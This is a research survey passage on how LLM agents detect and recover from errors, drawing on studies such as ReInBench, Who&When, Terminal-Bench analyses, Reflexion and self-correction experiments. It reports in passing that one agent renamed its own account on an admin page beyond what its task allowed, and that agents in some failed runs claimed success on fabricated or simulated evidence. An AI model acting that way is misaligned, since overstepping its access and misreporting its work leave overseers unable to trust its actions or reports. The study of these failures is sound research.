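In a harder version, the history included a notice that the lock had changed, so the model had to update its belief. Without reasoning, it tended to follow the outdated information. It moved the newly locked file in 17 pairs and the newly unlocked one in only 4. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked one in 37. Here, written reasoning helped the model replace an outdated belief with a current one, which is the kind of correction ReAct requires.

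But an agent's dependence on its written reasoning can also preserve an error. When the inserted reasoning treated the file as unlocked, the model moved the locked file in 39 pairs, and changing the history while keeping that reasoning made a difference in at most two. An agent may therefore act on a wrong conclusion it has written down even when its context contains the evidence against it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in 396 mismatched pairs of prompts and reasoning. On average, the models gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the transplanted reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that matched the actual prompt.

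Some experiments show a smaller effect. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene or hold back. Removing the model's reasoning changed many of its decisions, but replacing it with neutral filler changed even more, which suggests that much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format. After allowing for this, the content of the reasoning had a measurable but modest influence. The stock-phrase test was therefore a useful control, even though its results for GPT-4 don't hold for newer models in general.

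Whether extra thinking raises success depends on the task. Removing a scratchpad tool from one scaffold lowered its score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, from 57.50% to 51.75%, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). In *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), forcing customer-service agents to think before every step did not consistently help a group of models that included GPT-5.

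A scaffold can also either keep the model's earlier thinking in the context or delete it. MiniMax (2025) compared the two with its own model. Keeping the thinking raised the score from 64 to 87 on Tau², a customer-service benchmark, and from 31.4 to 44.0 on BrowseComp, which tests difficult web research. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the score rose only from 67.2 to 69.4. Deleting history had helped in the running-sum task, but an agent doing web research needs a record of which leads it has ruled out and why. Deleting the thinking may also lower scores partly because it gives the model a different kind of context from the one it was trained on.

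### How often the loop repairs itself

None of these experiments measured how many errors an agent repairs. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did, using ReInBench, a dataset of 1,259 recorded runs containing 1,403 errors. Most of the runs come from OSWorld, where three models operated desktop programs and browsers by looking at screenshots. The rest are web tasks that GPT-5 carried out in the SeeAct scaffold. Nobody helped the agents during the runs, but any retries or reflection built into an agent counted as part of its own recovery.

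In one run, an agent looking for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" into it. It noticed the problem one step later and took three more steps to reopen the airline's site so it could resume the search.

Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, independently labelled the runs. They marked where each error began, where the agent visibly recognised it and where, if anywhere, the recorded state showed that the error or its effect was gone. Three researchers then checked every label. When the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and discussed it until they agreed. They could see the models' labels, which may have influenced them. Errors that both the models and the researchers missed are not counted, and if agents are less likely to repair such errors, the true recovery rates are lower than reported.

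Agents recovered from 54.8% of the errors on OSWorld tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The two groups also differ in model and scaffold, so the gap doesn't show that errors are harder to recover from on websites. The web recordings also lacked screenshots, so the labellers had less evidence that an agent had recovered. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised its mistake. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages without learning anything new, then choose the right product.

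Duan and colleagues' counts for the OSWorld tasks also show how many errors each model left behind:

| Model | Errors per run | Share recovered | Unrecovered errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left about a third as many unrecovered errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This was due somewhat more to making fewer errors than to repairing a larger share of them. Kimi K2.5 recovered from a smaller share of its errors than Sonnet 4.5 but ended with slightly fewer unrecovered errors because it made fewer overall.

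On the tasks where all three models made errors, the recovery rates were 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 52.7% for Kimi K2.5, so an easier set of tasks does not explain Sonnet 4.5's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The errors may still differ, since a stronger model may make mistakes that are easier to repair. The models also often succeeded on different tasks, with all three repairing all their errors on only 7.8% of the shared tasks where at least one did.

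When agents recovered from an error, they usually did so quickly, in a median of two steps on OSWorld tasks and three on web tasks. They typically recognised the error about one step after making it, but the time they then took to correct it varied more. The slowest recoveries took 78 steps on OSWorld and 48 on the web. These times cover only errors that the agents repaired, so they don't measure how long an unnoticed error would last.

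*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) gives a second estimate of recovery for web tasks. A step-by-step agent recovered from about 36% of its departures from the path a person took. This is close to ReInBench's 32.8%, but the two figures measure different things, because a departure from a person's path may be harmless.

ReInBench also offers some evidence that agents benefit from recovering earlier in the same run. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked before. Another possible explanation is that some types of error are both common and easy to fix. An agent that repeats a mistake it has already repaired hasn't learned to avoid it. Reflection between separate attempts at a task is meant to help agents learn to avoid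 such mistakes.

Agents completed the task much more often when they repaired every error than when they repaired only some or none. Among 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none. This is a correlation, since Duan and colleagues did not randomize which errors were repaired, and easy tasks and strong models make both recovery and completion more likely. Runs with partial recovery must also contain at least two errors, so they may have been harder from the start, which could explain why partial recovery looks no better than none. Some unrepaired errors do no lasting harm, since agents completed about a fifth of the runs in which they repaired nothing.

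The four models that Duan and colleagues studied are all older than the frontier models of late 2026. GPT-6.1-sol, which helped label the errors, is newer than all four. The improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 suggests that current models recover more often, but ReInBench doesn't measure by how much.

A scaffold that detects an error must decide whether to step in or let the agent continue. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict whether the agent will recover on its own. It receives the goal and up to five steps ending with the error, and combines classifiers trained on past recoveries with a language model's judgement. Its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recovered and unrecovered errors, was between 73% and 74% for the three OSWorld models. Asking only a language model for the prediction gave scores between 62% and 73%.

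ReCoF still missed between 25% and 41% of the errors that agents never recovered from, depending on the model. It also needs the step where the error occurred as input, so it is useful only after something else has found the error. Duan and colleagues tested its predictions but did not test whether acting on them would help agents complete more tasks.

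## How agents notice or miss their own errors

About a quarter of the recoveries in ReInBench came without any visible sign that the agent had recognised its mistake. An agent on a long task can't rely on recovering by chance. To repair an error deliberately, it has to notice that something is wrong and then work out which earlier step caused it. Agents often notice a symptom but misjudge its cause, so they repair the wrong thing.

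### The colleague who never got the question

An error can remain in plain view for a long time, as it did when an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" in a run from the benchmark TheAgentCompany. The agent could have searched the directory to find the real Alex Turner, but it opened the user administration page and changed its own account's name instead. Wang and colleagues, who traced the error through a log of 201 events, place its origin at this decision, which also went beyond what the task allowed.

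The agent then sent its question to a different colleague, addressing the message to Alex. It now believed that it had asked Alex Turner and that a reply would come, so each of the next 81 turns of waiting looked reasonable on its own.

Both actions were technically valid, so neither gave the agent an obvious warning. An administrator can rename an account, and a chat program delivers a message to whoever the sender picks. But two observations in the log showed evidence of the mistake, and the agent neither remarked on them nor changed course. Comparing the recipient's name with the name in the task would have exposed the error before the agent began waiting for a reply. The scaffold had no rule that might also have exposed it, such as one making the agent review its last message after ten turns without a reply.

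The agent also kept reporting that it was waiting, which restated the false belief. In the locked-file experiment, a model tended to follow a written conclusion even when the record contradicted it. The agent's reports may have affected it in a similar way, although nobody has tested that on this run.

### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 come from Who&When, a collection of 184 failed attempts at research questions, assembled by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Some of these runs used Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In the others, a program called CaptainAgent built a team of "experts" for each question. The remaining seven come from a second public collection, MAD.

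A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in 38 fields, following a protocol of about four pages. It had to find the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. It then recorded where the error began, how it spread, whether anything in the run contradicted it, who noticed it and what anyone did about it. For every step it named, Claude had to cite the place in the log so that readers could check it.

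In the Who&When runs, the median error began 18% of the way through, or at step 9 of a 50-step run. In 42% of cases, the error began when an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision, and in another 26%, when an agent invented a fact or result. Some agents, for instance, passed a tool a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY", and the tool reported success.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), some observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents seldom made use of it:

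| Contrary evidence before the failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| In an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| In the log, but no agent saw it | 1 |

Agents therefore had the evidence but did not act on it in 60 of the 68 runs (88%). In one of these, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

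An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). In 17 of these, the agent that had erred or its orchestrator flagged it. In 14 other runs, an agent expressed doubt, such as by asking for verification, but nobody followed up. Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning, but no response removed the whole error and only four removed part of it. For example, Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a ledger that it can use to detect loops. After it detected one, its new plan typically changed the next action but didn't correct the underlying false belief, and the agents got stuck again in a slightly different way.

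The study found no response that removed the error, partly because of its design. Claude recorded only errors whose consequences reached the final failure, so any error that an agent fully repaired was left out. Agents did repair some errors in these runs. In 11 runs, Claude placed the origin later than the step that Who&When's human annotators had blamed, and in most of these the blamed step was a real error that the agents later fixed.

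The 72% figure also lacks a comparison, because every run in the sample failed. The study therefore can't show how often successful runs contain contrary evidence, or how often agents in those runs use it. Claude also read each run to its end before writing anything, so a clue that looks decisive in hindsight may have been one of many ambiguous details at the time.

No human annotated the runs with the same protocol, so the main outside check is Who&When's own labels, which mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The step Claude marked as the error's origin was within one step of the label in 59% of the 88 runs. Where the two differed, Claude usually marked an earlier step, often because a wrong assumption had entered the plan some steps before an agent acted on it. The two answers are compatible in such cases.

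The data are also old, since the CaptainAgent teams ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes Who&When as small, with limited variety in its agents and tasks. The agents didn't cause all of the failures. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter crashed the orchestrator, and in 25 of those the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Who&When attributes 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator. The percentages may not apply to a single agent running on a current model.

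### Early errors and late signals

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that covers newer models and includes successful runs. It examined 1,794 runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three scaffolds. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, in which an agent works through a command line and a test suite checks the final state. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then reviewed the runs and settled every label.

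In each of the 1,184 failed runs, the annotators marked three steps: the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure; the point of no return, after which they saw no successful correction; and the first visible sign of trouble. The median positions were steps 7, 12 and 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The first visible sign therefore tended to appear after the point of no return. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step, although in 239 runs it was more than ten. The annotators judged the point of no return in hindsight, from the agent's failure to recover, and a better agent might have recovered after it.

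In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed but printed nothing, so GPT-5 assumed it had worked and wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that the folder was not a repository. Printing the name of the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the error.

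Desktop agents face similar delays. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) defines the "error horizon" as the number of steps between an error and the point where it becomes explicit, and reports a median of 17 in a test set designed for recovery on long tasks. The delays in ReInBench are much shorter, but they cover only errors that the agents later repaired.

Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to misuse of information the agent had or could easily have obtained, and 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or skill. The most common single cause was an unchecked assumption (30.7%). In one such run, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the message "sudo: not found", which meant only that the sudo program was missing. It concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder it needed, built a substitute elsewhere and carefully verified it. *PIVOT* (2026) traced wrong answers back to the earliest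 decision that could plausibly have changed the result, and also found that agents failed most often by ignoring information rather than lacking it.

Wang and colleagues found unused evidence in most failed runs, while Zhao and colleagues attributed only 4.1% of decisive errors to an agent continuing despite evidence against its assumption. These findings are compatible because Zhao and colleagues classified how errors start, whereas Wang and colleagues counted evidence that appeared at any time before the failure. Agents apparently adopt a wrong belief for many reasons and then overlook evidence against it.

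Agents also made errors in successful runs, and in 71% of those runs they recovered from at least one. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and in only 37% of failed runs before the point of no return. This gap probably exaggerates the difference in alertness. Responses in failed runs count only up to that point, which came at a median of step 12, while successful runs have no such cutoff, so their agents had more time to respond.

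Many agents noticed a problem after recovery was out of reach. In 24% of failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing a problem it had misdiagnosed. These runs accounted for 39% of all steps wasted after that point, and they continued for a median of 21 steps. Only 18% of the agents stopped quickly. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed attempts 12, so a long repair is a reason to question the diagnosis, though some errors are harder to fix.

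In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point of no return. A scaffold that relies on the agent's own report is therefore least likely to detect an error when the error can no longer be repaired.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether another model could catch failures as they happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of a run, without knowing how it ended, and judged whether the run was already beyond recovery. When it said yes, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the runs that were beyond recovery. Adding the task's main requirements to its input raised that share to 28.8%. The requirements helped most when the agent had neglected one of them, raising detection from 3% to 22%. Claude flagged fewer than one failure in ten before the point of no return. Failures are evidently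 much easier to detect in a finished log than in an unfinished one, which is another reason not to assume that agents could have used all the evidence Wang and colleagues found.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Zhang and colleagues gave a formal definition of the step to blame when they built Who&When. Let Z = 1 if a run τ fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistake at step t with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and let the later ones adjust, and call the result τ′. The mistake is decisive if

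Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes pass this test, only the earliest counts. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total reading the logs and applying the definition. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels at first and settled those by discussion.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that language models were bad at locating the mistake in a log of agents' work. The models read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half they thought contained the mistake. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for identifying the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time.

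*AgentDebug* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of diagnosis to recover from errors. After a run fails, it sorts the errors by where they arose, such as in the agent's memory, planning or actions, and looks for the one that caused the others. It then reruns the task from that step with feedback on what to correct. On annotated failures from ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop, it identified the right step 17% more often than the strongest alternative. The feedback raised task success by 26% in relative terms, which would take an agent from 50% to 63%, for example. Because AgentDebug reruns steps the agent has already taken, it suits tasks that can be safely repeated.

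In *AgentDebugX*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues organise the same kind of repair as a loop that detects the failure, attributes it to a step, recovers and reruns. An error often appears at a different step from the one that caused it, so their toolkit investigates the run over several turns to find the root cause.

A partial diagnosis may be of little use. *BenchTrace* (2026) had models reflect on a failure and then tested whether they avoided it. Nearly all the models detected that something had gone wrong, but detection did not predict whether they avoided the failure. Models that also identified the right step but gave the wrong reason avoided it less often than the rest. Only models that detected the failure and identified both the right step and the right reason did significantly better. This is a correlation, and the models that diagnosed correctly may have been more capable. Still, the result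 fits the looping orchestrator in Magentic-One, which detected that it was stuck but kept the assumption that had caused the loop.

Blaming a failure on a single step also has weaknesses. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted software-repair agents from successive points in failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each one, to show where recovery was still possible. They compared these estimates with the "first mistakes" that four frontier models had marked in the logs. Models from different families chose the same step in only 21 of 57 cases, and the newest models found mistakes in at least 8 out of 10 successful runs. Those mistakes may well have been real, since successful agents often make errors and repair them. Labelling a step as a mistake therefore doesn't show that it caused the failure, and this also applies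 to the AI-written annotations of the 95 runs.

### Judging one's own work

All these judges assess another agent's run, but an agent recovering by itself has to judge its own, which seems to be harder for models. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, compared the two abilities using ReflecTool-Bench, a set of 968 annotated dialogues in which an assistant uses tools from 10 domains. They inserted both user and assistant errors into the dialogues. In the critique task, a model diagnoses errors in a dialogue between others. In the self-reflection task, it has to find and repair mistakes in its own earlier tool use.

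Across 12 models, performance dropped sharply from critique to self-reflection. The models reliably identified the user's errors but had trouble with the assistant's. One possible reason is that a model treats its own earlier statements as settled, as the experiments with transplanted reasoning suggest. But the tasks also differ in that self-reflection requires the model to repair the error. And since Liu and colleagues planted the errors, some may have been mistakes the model would not have made itself.

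An agent has to read the result of an action correctly before it can judge whether the action worked. This is especially hard for agents that operate a computer through screenshots. Some scaffolds add a "reflector", a model that compares the screen before and after each action and judges whether the action succeeded. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) examined the failures of one such agent on OSWorld tasks. In 43 of 223 failures (19%), the reflector had misidentified what changed on the screen. In another 18, it identified the change correctly but misjudged whether the action had succeeded. A reflector redesigned around the visual differences an action causes reduced misidentified changes to 14 of 199 failures (7%), while misjudged outcomes fell only from 18 to 13. Much of the original reflector's trouble was therefore in reading the screen,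 and more careful reasoning about the same screenshots might not have fixed it.

### What an error message contains

When a tool rejects a request, the rejection alerts the agent to an error, and the agent's next step depends partly on the tool's reply. *Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo, 2026) tested three kinds of reply with a recipe-conversion service. (An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.) The service enforced rules that a model could not easily guess, such as a ban on coconut milk in French dishes or a requirement for one certified brand of gluten-free flour.

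The generic reply stated only that validation had failed. The plain-English reply gave the reason, for example that coconut milk is not traditional in French cuisine. The structured reply added a machine-readable suggestion of the exact change to make, such as a substitute ingredient. Each model made 30 attempts with each kind of reply, three at each of ten tasks, and could retry within a limit of five.

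| Model | Generic reply | Reason in plain English | Reason plus structured fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7% | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Stating the reason helped every model. Adding the fix helped the two Claude models a great deal and roughly halved the tokens they used per success. For GPT-4o mini, the further gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The fix mattered most in a task that broke three rules at once. The models completed it in seven of nine attempts with the structured reply, which included the fix, and in none of nine with either of the other replies. The fix added little when a model could calculate the answer from the reason alone. In one task that required scaling quantities exactly, the plain-English reply did slightly better, with eight successes out of nine against six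 for the structured reply.

Canedo concludes that structure helps more than longer explanations, but the experiment doesn't separate structure from content, because only the structured reply contained the answer. In an earlier version, the plain-English replies also contained the literal fix, and the two formats did about equally well. Canedo treated this as a leak and removed it. The task descriptions had leaked answers too, so the earlier result isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that much of the benefit came from being given the fix, in either format. The scaffold also copied the suggested values into the next request before calling the model again, so some recoveries may be due more to the scaffold than to the model's understanding of the error.

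A repeat with a fictitious billing service gave a more extreme result. All 90 attempts with structured replies succeeded, compared with 47.8% of those with plain-English reasons and 45.6% of those with generic messages, so the reason alone made almost no difference here. Canedo's team wrote both the billing rules and the suggestions, and they treat the perfect score with caution.

Better replies can help only with errors that a service can detect. The shop's database could have rejected the shipping date only if someone had written a rule for it, such as one that compared each date with the payment record.

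## Reflection and self-correction

An agent can look for problems through reflection even when no tool reports one. Researchers use "reflection" and "self-correction" for three procedures. In intrinsic self-correction, a model rereads its answer and revises it with no new information. In revision after outside feedback, the model first sees something new, such as a search result or a failed test. In a retry, the agent starts the task again with notes on what went wrong. Success with one procedure is weak evidence for the others, because they differ in what new information, if any, the model has on its second try.

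### Self-Refine and CRITIC

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used a single model to write, criticise and revise. The model M writes a first draft y₀ for an input x. It then writes feedback on the draft, and uses the feedback and all earlier drafts to write a better one:

fbₜ = M(x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

The loop ends after at most four rounds, or earlier if the feedback contains a stop signal. Examples in the prompt show the model how to write feedback that identifies a specific flaw and proposes a fix. In one case, a program added the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The model wrote feedback describing this as slow and suggesting the formula n(n + 1)/2, then rewrote the program to use it.

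Across seven tasks, the refinement loop improved scores by about 20 percentage points on average, but the gains varied a lot. GPT-4's refined dialogue replies beat the originals in 74.6% of comparisons, while its maths score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The maths gain was small because the feedback was poor. ChatGPT judged that everything looked good in 94% of the maths cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, maths scores rose by more than five points.

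In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) gave the model tools to check its answers. After answering, the model queries a search engine or runs its program in a Python interpreter. It then reads the result, writes a critique and revises the answer, for up to three rounds on factual questions and four on mathematics. To measure what the tools contributed, Gou and colleagues also ran the loop without them. In another version, they used the correct answers to ensure that the model revised only its wrong answers. The table shows the percentage of questions ChatGPT answered correctly in three sets of factual questions and in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

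| Test | First answer | Revised without tools | Revised with tools | With tools, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| HotpotQA | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| GSM8K | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |

Tools improved CRITIC's results on every test, though most of the gain on GSM8K came without them. Part of the gain on factual questions came from access to a search engine, which the model lacked when it wrote its first answer. When the first answer came from a ReAct agent that could already search, CRITIC still raised ChatGPT's score on AmbigNQ from 52.0% to 60.4%, but lowered it on HotpotQA from 39.1% to 37.9%.

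Feedback from a tool can also contain too little information to help. An older model, text-davinci-003, lost 3.3 points on simple arithmetic problems even with the interpreter. Running a program reveals a crash or an odd result, but a program that answers the wrong question may produce neither.

### Reflexion: trying again with notes

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied reflection to whole tasks. Its scaffold has four parts. The *actor* is the agent that attempts the task, for example with ReAct. The *evaluator* judges the attempt, and may be a simple rule, a set of tests or another model. If the attempt failed, a *self-reflection* model reads the trajectory and the verdict and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do instead. The *memory* usually keeps the last one to three notes. The scaffold then resets the environment, and the actor starts again with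 the notes in its context. The model's weights never change, so the agent learns only through the notes.

In Reflexion's tests on ALFWorld, a household text game, the evaluator was a rule that ended an attempt if the agent took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action with the same result. With up to 12 retries, the Reflexion agent, based on GPT-3, solved 130 of 134 games. An agent that got the same resets but no notes from earlier attempts stopped improving after six or seven attempts, and its final success rate was 22 percentage points lower.

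In one game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, picked up the mug, went to desk 2, and tried and failed to switch on the lamp from there. It then wrote a note saying that it should have looked for the lamp first and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next attempt it went straight to desk 1 and solved the game. The diagnosis was doubtful, since the order of the search hadn't caused the failure, but the location was useful because the reset had put everything back in the same place. Some of Reflexion's gain on ALFWorld may therefore come from remembering where objects are rather than from understanding mistakes.

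For programming tasks, the model wrote up to six of its own tests, ran its code against them and reflected on any failures. This raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but lowered it from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar set. The results differed because the model's tests were less reliable on MBPP. Programs that passed all of them were still wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, so the agent often stopped too early on MBPP.

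An experiment on 50 hard Rust programming problems measured the effects of tests and written reflection, separately and together. GPT-4 solved 60% of the problems with neither, 60% with tests alone, 52% with reflection alone, and 68% with both. Reflection alone lowered the score because, without tests, GPT-4 had no way to check whether its code was already correct and kept making harmful edits.

Reflection did not help on WebShop, a shopping site. Shinn and colleagues ran an agent on 100 shopping requests and stopped after four attempts because it showed no sign of improving and its notes were unhelpful. They thought the task demanded more variety than the agent could produce. A shop's search engine handles ambiguous queries badly, so the agent must write a substantially different query. In ALFWorld, by contrast, the agent can see much of what it can do next.

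Reflexion also needs a task that can be restarted and a signal that the attempt failed. ALFWorld provides both. For HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues obtained the signal by comparing each answer with the correct one, but a user with a real question wouldn't have the correct answer to compare against. The agent in the shop example has neither. Once it has deleted the old table, starting again won't bring back the order dates, and it has received no signal that the copy failed.

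### The objection about correct labels

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that several reported gains from self-correction depended on access to the correct answers. They had models review and revise their answers for up to two rounds on tests including CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. In one version, the experimenters used the correct answers, or labels, to stop the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

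| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with labels | Revised twice, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

With labels, revision can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, a label also lets a model rule out a wrong first choice, so even random guessing among the remaining options would raise the score. Without labels, every score in the table fell. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the maths problems, and when it changed an answer, it turned a right one into a wrong one more often than the reverse. The wording of the review prompt made a difference, but none of the three that Huang and colleagues tried raised GPT-4-Turbo's score above that of its first answers.

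"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also argues that a method that calls the model several times should be compared with other methods that use the same number of calls. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers to GSM8K problems, accuracy was 83.0% with nine responses per problem, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

The other comparison concerned vague first instructions. One *Self-Refine* task required a text that used 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them. Refinement had raised coverage from 44% to 67%. When the first prompt asked for all the concepts, the first draft covered 81.8% of them, and refinement lowered that to 75.1%.

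A year later, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, looked for the same problems across the field. They found no major study in which a model had reliably corrected its own answers through prompting alone, except on tasks where checking is unusually easy. Listing politicians born in New York is one such task, because a model can check each name separately. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, and after fine-tuning on large amounts of data. They identified producing feedback as the bottleneck, since models could generally use good feedback when they were given it.

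### When revision helps

The disagreement becomes clearer with some arithmetic. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers, r the repair rate (the share of wrong answers that revision makes right) and h the harm rate (the share of right answers that revision makes wrong). Accuracy after one revision is

p′ = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

Subtracting p gives a change of (1 − p)r − ph, so revision helps only if

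(1 − p)r > ph

Self-correction is more likely to lower accuracy when a model's first answers are mostly right, because it has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, then corrects 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. It corrects 30 answers and spoils 45, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. To break even, it would have to correct 45% of its wrong answers. With the same two rates, a weaker model that started at 50% accuracy would improve to 62.5%.

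Correct labels set h to zero, so revising with them never lowers accuracy. If r and h stay the same in each round, accuracy approaches r / (r + h) wherever it started, so more rounds can't make up for poor rates. In the example, this limit is 0.857. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models repeated revision in this way, and its experiments support treating the two rates as constant.

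*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) shows that each rate is the product of two probabilities. The repair rate is the chance of detecting a wrong answer multiplied by the chance of fixing it once detected. The harm rate is the chance of a false alarm multiplied by the chance that the rewrite breaks a right answer. Models are known to be weak at detecting errors in their own work, but better detection alone isn't enough. A model that never learned an obscure fact will usually give another wrong answer when told that its first was wrong, unless it is also given the right value. A search engine can help with both detecting errors and correcting them.

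### Newer models

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent models without outside feedback and counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong, which lets us calculate the rates. In the table, SAT is a logic puzzle in which a model must make a long formula true, BBEH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains expert-level questions. The BBEH and HLE rows cover only multiple-choice questions.

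| Model and test | Accuracy before | Repair rate | Break-even repair rate | Harm rate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 73.7% | 0% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 19.6% | 20.4% | 37.9% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% | 17.3% | 9.8% | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.0% | 25.0% | 18.3% | 3.5% | 85.1% |

SAT puzzles are hard to solve but easy to check, so Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected most of its wrong answers and kept all its correct ones. On BBEH, the same model lost slightly more correct answers than it gained. DeepSeek V3.1 abandoned 63% of its correct answers on HLE, but its score still improved because it had so few correct answers to begin with. Gemini 3 Pro abandoned a much smaller share of its correct answers, but its gain on BBEH was too small to distinguish from chance.

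These results weaken the general claim that models can't correct themselves, and they are consistent with Kamoi and colleagues' conclusion about tasks that are easy to check. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting or other uses of the extra computation, so some of the gain may come simply from the model working on the problem for longer.

A highly accurate model can also correct few of its own errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected only 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8%. The errors that a strong model still makes are probably harder to correct. At those rates, the DeepSeek model would lose accuracy if it also changed more than about 1.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Asking a model to locate its error first lowered the correction rate. GPT-3.5's rate fell to 15.5%, perhaps because it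 often misidentified where the error was.

Reasoning models often reconsider their answers while thinking, without being prompted to. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight such models did after reaching their first candidate answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% of their later reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one, partly because many reflections followed an answer that was already right. The models also reflected more on easy problems, where they needed it least, than on hard ones.

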